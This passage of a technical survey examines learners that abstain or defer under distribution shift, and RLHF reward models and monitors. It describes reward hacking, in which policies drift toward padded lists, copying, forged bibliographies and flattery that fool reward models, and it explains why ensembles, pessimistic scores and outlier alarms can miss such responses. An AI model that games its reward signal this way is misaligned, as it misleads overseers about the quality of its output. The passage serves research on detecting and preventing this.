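From then on, the learner is wrong every time Ann and Carl are both there. It never detects these errors, because it no longer refuses and so no longer receives answers.

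The algorithm's one sign of misspecification is that no hypothesis survives, which can't happen on a yes-or-no question. The learner gets an answer only when some survivors predict "yes" and others "no", so at least one hypothesis fits whichever answer arrives. The owner could fix this by acting as an external anchor, sometimes reporting what happened after a confident forecast. The fight between Ann and Carl would then eliminate the last hypothesis and show that the set was wrong. The definition makes the problem worse by requiring the limit on refusals to hold even when the truth is outside the set. Li, Littman and Walsh left open how to adapt their framework to that case.

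Enlarging the set to include every possible assignment of answers to inputs guarantees that it contains the truth, but the remaining candidates then give conflicting answers for every input that hasn't come up before. The learner can therefore only memorise, and in the bar example it might refuse 1,024 times.

A structural assumption is a compromise between the two. In another example, the cost of a road is a weighted sum of three features, with unknown weights. After learning that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1, the learner can work out that (0, 1, 1) costs 2. It can't derive the cost of (0, 0, 1), so it has to find out. An ordinary regression on the same data could settle on equal weights, estimate a cost of 14 for a route that really costs 12, and therefore stay forever on a route that costs 13.

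Noise makes refusals much more common. By the paper's formula, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), a learner may refuse up to 185 times when estimating a coin's probability of heads to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and up to about 18,400 times when estimating it to within 0.01. For weighted sums of d features, noise raises the limit from d refusals to roughly d³/ε⁴. Some simple rules can require many refusals even without noise, such as a rule that a case is positive only if certain features are all present. With n candidate features, a learner that may guess can find this rule after at most n + 1 mistakes (61 for 60 features), while one that may not guess can need on the order of 2^(n/2) refusals (about a billion for 60 features).

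### Rejecting a whole batch

An operator often has plenty of new conversations that nobody has labelled. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner for this situation. It takes labelled training examples and an unlabelled test batch, and either rejects the batch or accepts it and outputs a classifier. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

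- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, the classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs from the test distribution.
- **Completeness:** if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

The test inputs may differ from the training inputs in any way, but in the basic version the right answer for each input stays the same, so the only change is covariate shift.

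One of the paper's algorithms handles classifiers that split the inputs with a flat boundary through the centre of the data. In two dimensions the boundary is a straight line. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Fit a boundary to the labelled training data.
2. Take all boundaries whose direction is very close to the fitted one. With enough training data, the true boundary is almost certainly among them.
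3. For each test input, check whether all these boundaries give it the same label. If they don't, the input is disputed.
4. Reject the batch if more than 3ε/4 of its inputs are disputed. Otherwise, output the fitted boundary.

The fitted boundary and the true one can differ only on disputed inputs, so the error is small when a small share of inputs is disputed. The algorithm can establish this without any test labels.

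Suppose the training data fix the direction of the line to within 1 degree. The disputed inputs then lie in two thin wedges covering 4 of the 360 degrees, or 1.1% of inputs from a round, bell-shaped cloud. With ε at 5%, the threshold is 3.75%, so a familiar batch passes. A batch with 20% of its inputs in the wedges fails. A batch far from all the training data but well away from the line also passes, rightly, because the classifier is still correct there. A detector that measures only novelty would raise a false alarm on that batch.

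The proof assumes that the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve. This assumption ensures that a boundary with few training errors has nearly the right orientation, and that few familiar inputs lie close to that boundary. Other algorithms in the paper replace the Gaussian with related distributions or with uniformly random strings of yes-or-no features.

For more complex classifiers, such as decision trees, an algorithm by Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan computes the average of each feature and of each product of up to k features, and rejects the batch if any average differs noticeably from its training value. With 1,000 numerical features and k = 4, there are about 42 billion averages. For some classes, no efficient method exists. For example, to learn monotone rules, in which adding a feature can never turn a "yes" into a "no", any such learner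 needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples when the number of features d is large. That is about a trillion examples for d = 1,000.

The learner rejects the whole batch because its evidence is about proportions. An average that is too high shows that the batch has changed, but not which conversations are responsible. In a related framework, PQ learning, the learner abstains on individual inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that rejecting batches and abstaining on inputs are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, if one assumes nothing about the training distribution. A learner that rejects a batch has in effect told two sets of inputs apart, and the proof amplifies this ability until it can sort individual inputs. Without assumptions about the training distribution, both tasks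 are believed to be intractable even for flat boundaries. The paper also shows that, for flat boundaries, the learner can avoid this intractability if it can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test batch.

With assumptions about the training distribution, efficient abstention on single inputs is possible for many classes. The method in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) fits a classifier and then looks for a polynomial that takes large values much more often on the test inputs than on the training inputs. It discards the inputs with the largest values and repeats the search. If the learner may refuse a share η of familiar inputs, the share of test inputs that it accepts and gets wrong is at most

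λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε.

Here opt is the lowest training error of any classifier in the class, and λ_train and λ_test are the training and test errors of the classifier that does best on both datasets combined. If opt and λ_train are both 0.1%, the middle term is 2% when the learner may refuse 10% of familiar inputs, but 20% when it may refuse only 1%. Monitors for rare failures need a false positive rate far below 1%, and at such rates the bound soon becomes too weak to guarantee anything.

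Concept shift, where the right answers change, can make the guarantee useless. Let λ be the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. Under concept shift, soundness guarantees only that the error is at most a constant times λ, plus ε. If the playlist operator's ban on explicit lyrics changes the right answer for 5% of conversations, every classifier gets those wrong under either the old rule or the new one, so λ is at least 5%. For the method that compares averages, the bound is 32λ + ε, which is over 100% here, yet completeness still requires the learner to accept the batch.

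Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightened the general bound by removing the separate term for training error. The bound still includes λ, which in general nobody can estimate without labels from the test distribution.

The definition also allows false alarms, because it requires acceptance only when the two distributions are identical, and in practice they never are. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that the first algorithms could reject a batch over a minuscule shift. It defines a tolerant version, in which the learner must also accept a batch whose distribution is close to the training distribution.

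### Asking a mentor before acting

Refusing does not prevent harm if the system has to act anyway. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help before each action. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a high average payoff, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

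Regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the agent's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. The agent never observes payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

The agent can only achieve this if it can apply an answer to similar inputs. The paper assumes local generalization, meaning that if the agent reuses the mentor's action for one input on another, the loss in payoff is at most L times the distance between the inputs, for some constant L. Even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't use an answer about one section to learn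 anything about the others.

In an example with a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, each wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and it picks the wrong action in about half of them. It then takes about 450,000 of these small risks and has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving them all, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived. More generally, if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1.

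Both goals become achievable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class can have a finite VC dimension, provided that the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. If an adversary picks the inputs exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. The algorithm has two parts:

- It keeps a weight for each of a finite number of policies that approximate the class. It asks the mentor at random moments and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently. This limits the number of mistakes.
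- Before acting on a policy, it looks for the nearest earlier question to which the mentor answered with the same action. If that question is too far away, it asks again. This limits the harm from any one mistake.

The random questions provide what the learner in the bar lacked, which is correct answers for cases that seem settled.

For inputs with n dimensions, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Without constants and logarithms, a million steps give:

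| Dimensions of the input | Regret factor | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 966,000 |

With 1,000 dimensions, bringing the regret factor down to one half would take 2^2001 steps. The agent's safety also depends on how safe the mentor is, because regret compares the agent with the mentor and not with perfect safety. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to build an application for which no nearly safe mentor exists.

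The 2024 paper covers only avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that also seek rewards, in environments with infinitely many states where some actions can't be undone. The agent's average regret per step and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero. Regret here compares the agent's performance with that of a mentor who started in the same state and acted independently. Some older definitions would count an agent as successful even if it caused a catastrophe early on, as long as it then did the best it could in the situation that remained.

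### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs no notion of distance between inputs. The agent starts with a countable set of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

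Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A bold plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0 in them, and a cautious plan is worth 0.5 in all three. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and picks the bold plan. With β = 0.95, it considers all three and picks the cautious one.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, so disagreement between the models is not enough on its own. It also defers if its own worst-case value is zero, so in the example with β = 0.95, an agent without the cautious plan would always defer.

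The main safety theorem covers events the designers never described. For any event that a program within certain computing limits can recognise, the model set includes a copy of the true world in which all rewards stop forever once the event happens. Until then, the copy behaves exactly like the true world, so no evidence can lower its probability relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers. Every plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds another plan or defers.

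With probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the copy's initial probability, the agent is never the first to cause the event. If w is one in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero, but they give no rate for either.

This result comes closer than the others to a guarantee against unmodeled change, because the builders don't have to foresee the event. It still requires the true world to be among the agent's models. Including all computable worlds would make that assumption harmless, but nobody can carry out the resulting calculation.

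### How far this is from a large reward model or monitor

| Learner | What must be true | What it declines | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Knows what it knows" | One of the hypotheses is correct | An input on which the survivors disagree | Someone who knows the correct answer |
| Testable learning | The right answers hardly change, and the training inputs follow a suitable distribution | A whole batch | Someone who can keep the classifier out of use or collect labels |
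| Asking a mentor | The mentor's policy comes from a learnable class, and similar inputs allow the same action | Inputs far from earlier questions, and a random sample of others | A nearly safe mentor, before each action |
| Pessimistic agent | The true world is among its models | Decisions with a worst case of zero, or well below what the mentor might achieve | A mentor who takes over the decision |

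A neural network with billions of parameters can represent too many hypotheses to list. Vast numbers of them fit the same training labels but differ on new inputs, so a learner that answered only when they all agreed would refuse almost everything. An ensemble of five networks is a practical substitute, but the proof doesn't apply to it, because all five can make the same error.

For reward models, which output a number, the closest result is *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025), which gives the first efficient algorithms for testable learning of neural networks. They are fast for a network with one hidden layer of smooth units and suitably bounded inputs. For deeper networks with more general units, the running time includes a factor of about 2^(k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε), where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is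 the depth. With 10 units, a depth of 3 and ε = 0.1, that factor is around 2^1260, ignoring constants and logarithms. Faster algorithms may exist. However, the guarantee covers a predictor that the algorithm fits itself, by a form of polynomial regression, not a reward model that a developer has already trained.

A reward model's inputs also change, because each round of training changes the responses that the language model writes. A batch that passed the test at the start is therefore weak evidence about later ones. Learners that know what they know and the results on asking a mentor both allow for changing inputs, but they require correct answers throughout the run. A person can't supply those for hundreds of thousands of responses, or for responses too complex for them to judge.

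Local generalization is doubtful for monitors too. The conversation in which the playlist function fails may differ from a successful one by a single error message, yet the monitor should give the opposite verdict. If the two lie close together in the monitor's representation, L has to be very large, and the limit on regret grows in proportion to L. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that an ordinary OOD detector could replace their distance check, but the agent would then ask for help only when that detector flagged something as unusual.

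## Experiments on reward models

A reward model can be exposed to unmodeled change even when nothing outside the training run changes, because the language model trained on its scores drifts toward responses unlike those that raters compared.

### How training creates its own shift

A standard reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same request. If it gives them scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a person would prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))), so a 2-point lead corresponds to an 88% chance of being preferred.

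In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, a reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Suppose 1% of responses end with a needless list of tips, and the reward model overrates these lists by 2 points. The updates make lists more common, then longer, until the policy writes lists unlike any that raters saw, whose scores may be even further off. This is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Underrating does less damage, because the policy stops writing the responses that the reward model underrates.

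Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward model's score, equal to β times the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. This slows the policy's drift, but *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) points out that it doesn't correct the reward model's errors. The penalty also limits real improvements to the policy.

A reward model's score rises during training whether or not the responses improve, so researchers study over-optimisation with a simulation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton described in 2022. In the simulation, a "gold" reward model labels pairs of responses in place of people. Researchers train a smaller "proxy" reward model on those labels, train the policy against the proxy, and then score the policy's responses with both reward models.

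Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, ran this test with a gold judge of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion and proxies of 70 million to 1.4 billion. The gold judge ranked two responses to each of 20,000 instructions. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. Late in training against an ordinary proxy, the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, so the proxy score did not reveal the turning point. The flipped labels made this divergence much worse.

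### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

The difference between the scores a reward model gives two responses implies how confident it is that one is better, so researchers can check whether that confidence falls when accuracy does. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, ran this check on a small open reward model trained to compare summaries. They translated the prompts, the responses or both from English into French, Spanish and German, and measured accuracy and calibration error. To compute calibration error, one sorts the predictions into ten bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A bin with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 65% has a gap of 15 percentage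 points.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses harmed reward models far more than unfamiliar prompts did. This is a problem for RLHF, where the responses can drift even if the prompts stay the same.

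To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With light damage to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original text. The reward model therefore failed loudly only when the damage was heavy, though it is unclear whether the original human preference still applied to the most damaged text. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy and confidence less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model scored summaries largely without regard to the text they summarised.

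They then tried an alarm that uses only the two scores, r₁ and r₂. It computes the energy score −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂), which is supposed to be higher for less familiar text. Its AUROC was 0.73 for translated responses, 0.63 for translated prompts and 0.77 for both. At a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate was between 60% and 72%.

This alarm has a further problem during training because it treats pairs with higher scores as more familiar. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give an energy of −1.3, while scores of 6 and 5 give −6.3. An over-optimised response has a high score by definition, so the formula would rate it as especially familiar, although LeVine and colleagues didn't test this case.

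### Ensembles that agree on familiar text

In an early test of reward-model ensembles, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. They suspected this was because all the members started from the same pretrained language model.

The next year, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles did reduce over-optimisation in simulations with a gold judge. Eisenstein and colleagues instead used human preference data and tested Gleave and Irving's explanation directly. A reward model gets its internal representations from pretraining on a large body of general text, then learns to score responses through fine-tuning on human comparisons. The researchers pretrained five networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each network five times with different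 seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each combination of three sizes (up to 3 billion parameters) and three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, continuing a helpful dialogue, and writing summaries that are consistent with a news article.

The 25 models performed almost equally well on familiar data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new responses, they chose different ones more than half the time on both the Reddit and dialogue tasks. During RLHF, the models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

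Reward models from the same pretraining run diverged less than models from different runs, but their agreement was misleading. When one model scored a response highest out of several, the others from its run also gave that response a high score, while models from other runs rated it significantly lower. Fine-tuning with a new seed starts from the same internal representations, so a misleading association in them can pass to every model from that run. A model from a new pretraining run may represent the text differently.

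An ensemble of reward models corrects more errors when its members come from different pretraining runs. In the Reddit task, the researchers drew many summaries from the starting policy, kept the one that the reward model or ensemble scored highest, and had a larger reward model compare it with an ordinary summary from the same policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run and 90% with five from different pretraining runs. In RLHF on the Reddit and dialogue tasks, the larger model's score eventually fell in many training runs that used a single reward model or an ensemble from one pretraining run. With ensembles from different pretraining runs, it fell only when the members were of the smallest size.

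The spread of an ensemble's scores is also a useful measure of disagreement only if the models share a common scale. Human comparisons determine only the difference between two scores for the same request. One model can score two responses 3 and 1 while another scores them −7 and −9. Both make the same prediction, so the 10-point gap between the models is an accident of training. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, which removes most of this arbitrary offset.

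### Errors that every member shares

Even the ensembles from different pretraining runs had errors in common. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained policies had moved far from the human preference data, and identified five:

- In dialogue, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the human data contained a list. After RLHF, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
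- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long. Raters had preferred longer summaries, but only slightly.
- The same summaries copied much more from the post, and the longest sequence of characters in common with it doubled.
- News summaries trained for consistency became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers, since a summary without details has fewer chances to contradict the article.

All members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores didn't prevent the changes. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, this happens because members tend to disagree on close calls but extrapolate in the same way far from the training data.

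Even growing disagreement between reward models may not help. Suppose five reward models add 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1 points for every extra sentence. Their bonuses range from 9 to 11 points at 10 extra sentences, and from 45 to 55 at 50. The spread and the mean both grow fivefold, so subtracting one standard deviation from the mean still leaves a bonus of about 0.92 points per sentence, and the policy keeps adding sentences.

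### Pessimistic scores

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are pessimistic because disagreement lowers the result. In the following example, the variance is multiplied by 0.1.

| Response | Five scores | True quality | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
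| Short, correct answer | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 5.0 | 4 | 4.95 |
| Padded answer | 2, 2, 8, 9, 9 | 2 | 6.0 | 2 | 4.65 |
| Forged bibliography | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 2 | 8.0 | 7 | 7.95 |

The mean ranks the padded answer above the correct one because three of the five models overrate the padded answer. Both pessimistic rules reverse that order. None of the rules affects the forgery much, because all five models overrate it.

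On real preference data, the rule for combining the reward models' scores mattered less than which models were in the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean helped slightly with small models on the Reddit task, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the other rules.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three rules are versions of one formula. They treat the reward for a response as a probability distribution, for which an ensemble's scores can serve as a sample. They then imagine an adversary who may shift probability towards low rewards but pays for each shift in KL divergence, at a price β. The worst reward the adversary can bring about is

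−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the distribution. If shifts are very expensive, this equals the mean. If they are nearly free, it equals the lowest possible score. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

The third rule is an approximation when rewards aren't normally distributed, and it can be a bad one. For the padded answer with β = 5, it gives 4.65 and the exact formula gives 4.91. With β = 1, it gives −0.75, well below the lowest score in the ensemble, while the exact formula gives 2.91. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to single low scores. But with five members, even the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. An alarm on individual responses would have the same problem, since a spread that looks unusual may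 be due to having only five scores.

The paper contains no experiments. It suggests taking β from the KL penalty already in use, so developers wouldn't have to choose a multiple. This works only if the variance tracks the real error, which it doesn't in the forgery example.

### Lowering a score is not raising an alarm

A pessimistic score changes what the policy learns, but it doesn't show the operator that the reward model is unreliable on that input. The padded answer receives 4.65 instead of 6, training continues, and the operator still sees only one number. The tool still fails silently, though the penalty may prevent some of the harm.

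An operator could also use this disagreement as an alarm, by recording the average variance for each batch of responses and pausing training when it passes a threshold. But if training also penalizes disagreement, the penalty steers the policy towards responses on which the members agree, including those they all misjudge. The recorded variance may then stay low while real quality falls.

Another way to use uncertainty is to give doubtful scores less weight. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training promotes or discourages the response.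 In the paper's example, a prompt asks for a brief tip, and a padded, heavily formatted answer scores 20 while a good short one scores 8. The padded answer gets an advantage of +1.66. It also raises the group's mean to 9, so the good answer gets −0.15 and training discourages it.

Pan and colleagues replace the single score with a set of quantiles, such as the values that the true rating should fall below 10% or 50% of the time. The middle quantile serves as the score. Held-out ratings determine how wide an interval between quantiles must be to contain the true rating about 90% of the time. A wide interval means an uncertain score. The method treats the width as noise and multiplies the advantage by

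signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

A response whose noise variance is nine times the signal variance keeps only a tenth of its influence.

The intervals identified the more reliable predictions. On three datasets of rated responses, the researchers kept the half of test cases with the narrowest intervals and measured R², the share of the variation in true ratings that the predictions explained.

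| Dataset | Random half | Best rival method | Narrowest intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

Pan and colleagues also claim in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they test only its predictions on fixed datasets and report no policy training. The interval guarantee assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ratings. Training the policy breaks that assumption, and they acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals unreliable. The method does not ensure that an over-optimised response gets a wide interval.

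### Compression that makes over-optimised responses stand out

The clearest case of an actual alarm is InfoRM, a reward model that Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and extended in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary reward model turns the internal state of a large network directly into a score. That state describes the text's topic, length and style, among other things, so the score can come to depend on features that just happened to accompany good responses. InfoRM first compresses the state into 128 or 256 numbers and computes the score from those alone.

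Let X be the pair of responses, S the compressed version and Y the raters' choice. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − w · I(X; S | Y).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards the compressed version for predicting the raters' choice. The second penalizes it for containing any other information about the responses, and the weight w sets the strength of this penalty.

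Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for text, so training uses a bound. For each response, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the list, and draws the number from that normal distribution. The penalty is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A number that keeps this mean and standard deviation for every response adds no penalty and carries no information about the response. A number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds a penalty of 3.81, or 0.38 after weighting by w = 0.1. Training keeps the number informative only if that improves the prediction of human choices by more than the weighted penalty.

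Miao and colleagues argue that compressing a reward model's internal representation makes over-optimised responses easier to detect. The compressed space consists mostly of features that matter to raters. Responses from the starting policy form a cluster there, and a response with an unusual combination of those features falls outside it. In an ordinary reward model, a response can be far from the cluster for many other reasons.

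The 2024 paper turned this into a statistic called the Cluster Separation Index. It groups the trained policy's responses into clusters, multiplies each cluster's size by the distance from its centre to the nearest response from the starting policy, and adds up the results. For example, a cluster of 90 responses at a distance of 0.1 and a cluster of 10 at a distance of 8 give an index of 9 + 80 = 89. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues note that the index reacts with some delay and requires generating responses to a separate set of test prompts.

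The 2025 paper replaced it with a statistic that has a natural threshold:

1. Collect responses from the starting policy and compute the mean and covariance of their compressed versions.
2. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of each response from the policy in training.
3. Compare it with a chi-squared distribution, which describes squared distances when the starting responses are normally distributed. Flag the response if a distance that large has a probability below 1%.
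4. Report the share of flagged responses, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

With 128 independent numbers, a typical response lies about 11.3 units from the centre, and the threshold is about 13.0. About 1% of responses should exceed it if nothing has changed. The actual false positive rate may be higher, because the researchers first discard the most extreme starting responses to make the rest look more like a normal distribution.

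Miao and colleagues tested the statistic with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 sets of prompts. The share of responses flagged as outliers was low early in training and rose sharply later. Over-optimised responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the trained policy's other responses. Neither straight-line distance nor the angle between responses separated the two groups clearly.

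Researchers can also use the statistic to monitor a policy that trains against a different reward model, with InfoRM serving only as the detector. In one experiment, they trained a policy against an ordinary reward model and stopped early when the outlier share crossed a threshold. The resulting policy was better than both one trained to the end and one trained with a KL penalty.

Using Mahalanobis distance to detect over-optimised responses doesn't carry over to ordinary reward models. In plots of an ordinary model's internal space, responses were more scattered, and many outliers were not over-optimised. A developer who applied the method to an existing reward model could therefore get both false alarms and misses, even with the same formula and threshold.

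The main weakness of this evidence is how the researchers decided which responses were over-optimised. They had no gold judge in these experiments, so they asked GPT-4 to look for severe repetition, excessive caution and irrelevant content, which are known and fairly obvious faults. A forged bibliography has none of them, so GPT-4 would probably label it normal, and the experiments can't show whether it would be an outlier. Compression also keeps whatever predicts the raters' choices, including their taste for flattery, so a flattering response may fall well inside the cluster.

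InfoRM also reduced over-optimisation. In the gold-judge simulation, both scores kept rising. With real preference data and Llama 2, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with InfoRM to one trained with an ordinary reward model in 58.5% of helpfulness comparisons, and preferred the other policy in 13.9%. Some over-optimisation remained on prompts that test harmlessness. On those prompts, InfoRM was compared with an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, using four language models. It lost slightly more comparisons than it won for one language model, and clearly more for another. Subtracting a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the score made InfoRM win more than it lost in both cases. Like the ensemble penalties, that subtraction is silent, but the outlier share can still be reported to the operator.

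### Does a cautious start make things worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that starting with a policy that stays close to familiar text can backfire, although it seems a sensible precaution if reward models fail far from their training data. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model. The versions used values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 for the DPO setting that controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three small reward models, using school mathematics problems whose answers they could check exactly.

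To measure over-optimisation, they divided the proxy score and the true accuracy by their starting values, then added up the amounts by which the first ratio exceeded the second over the run. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, and the most conservative version had the highest, and therefore worst, total.

There are good reasons not to rely on this result. Three results fall in a given order by chance one time in six, so the perfect ordering is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. The difference was also negative for most of each run, which by the paper's formula means that true accuracy had grown more than the proxy score, relative to their starting values. In the least conservative run, it reached about minus three million. The formula would produce such a value if measured accuracy began at zero and later reached about 36%, because it then divides by a tiny constant. A measure that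 behaves like this can't reliably rank three runs. The later training also penalised drift more strongly in the more conservative versions, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies.

Sahoo and colleagues' explanation is also poorly supported. They argue that conservative training makes responses less varied, which pushes them into regions where the reward models are uncertain. Entropy, their measure of variety, was almost the same for all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the conservative version's responses were closer to the reward models' training data, not further away. The paper's proof implies that entropy rises with the conservatism setting, which is the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support.

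As the setting increased, disagreement among the three reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09, while the distance from the models' training data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163. An alarm based on disagreement would therefore have ranked the three policies in the opposite order from one based on distance.

### What a gold judge cannot show

In most of these experiments, another learned model is used to judge which responses are good. In a gold-judge simulation, that model's scores are correct by definition. If the proxy and the gold judge both wrongly score a response as good, it counts as a success, and the error doesn't show up in the results.

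Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as a judge, but it had learned from the same human comparisons as the smaller ones. When they instead used PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen those comparisons, they found more over-optimisation in the same kind of run. An experimenter with only the first judge would have underestimated the problem. PaLM 2 may have blind spots of its own, and Miao and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts depended on how they worded the instructions.

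The simulation also makes the reward model's task too easy, because the gold judge applies one fixed standard to every response and is the same kind of network as the proxy. Flipping 25% of the judge's labels adds random noise, but people also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring a confident tone or failing to check a citation. A proxy can learn these mistakes, which is one way flattery can enter a product, as it did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

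Exact answers avoid the circularity, but open-ended requests don't have exact answers. For such requests, the experimenter needs people with the time and knowledge to check the policy's latest responses and judge them.

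## Experiments on probes that read a model's activations

A probe can use evidence that reward models and outside monitors don't have, because a model's activations may reveal deception or harmful intent that its text hides. But a probe learns from labelled examples, often only a few thousand, and its formula doesn't measure how far a new case is from them.

### Why distance doesn't lower confidence

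A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and an offset, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))).

x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the offset. Suppose there are two activations, with weights (2, 0) and no offset. In the training data, the activations are uncorrelated, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

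| Activations | w·x + b | Probe's probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
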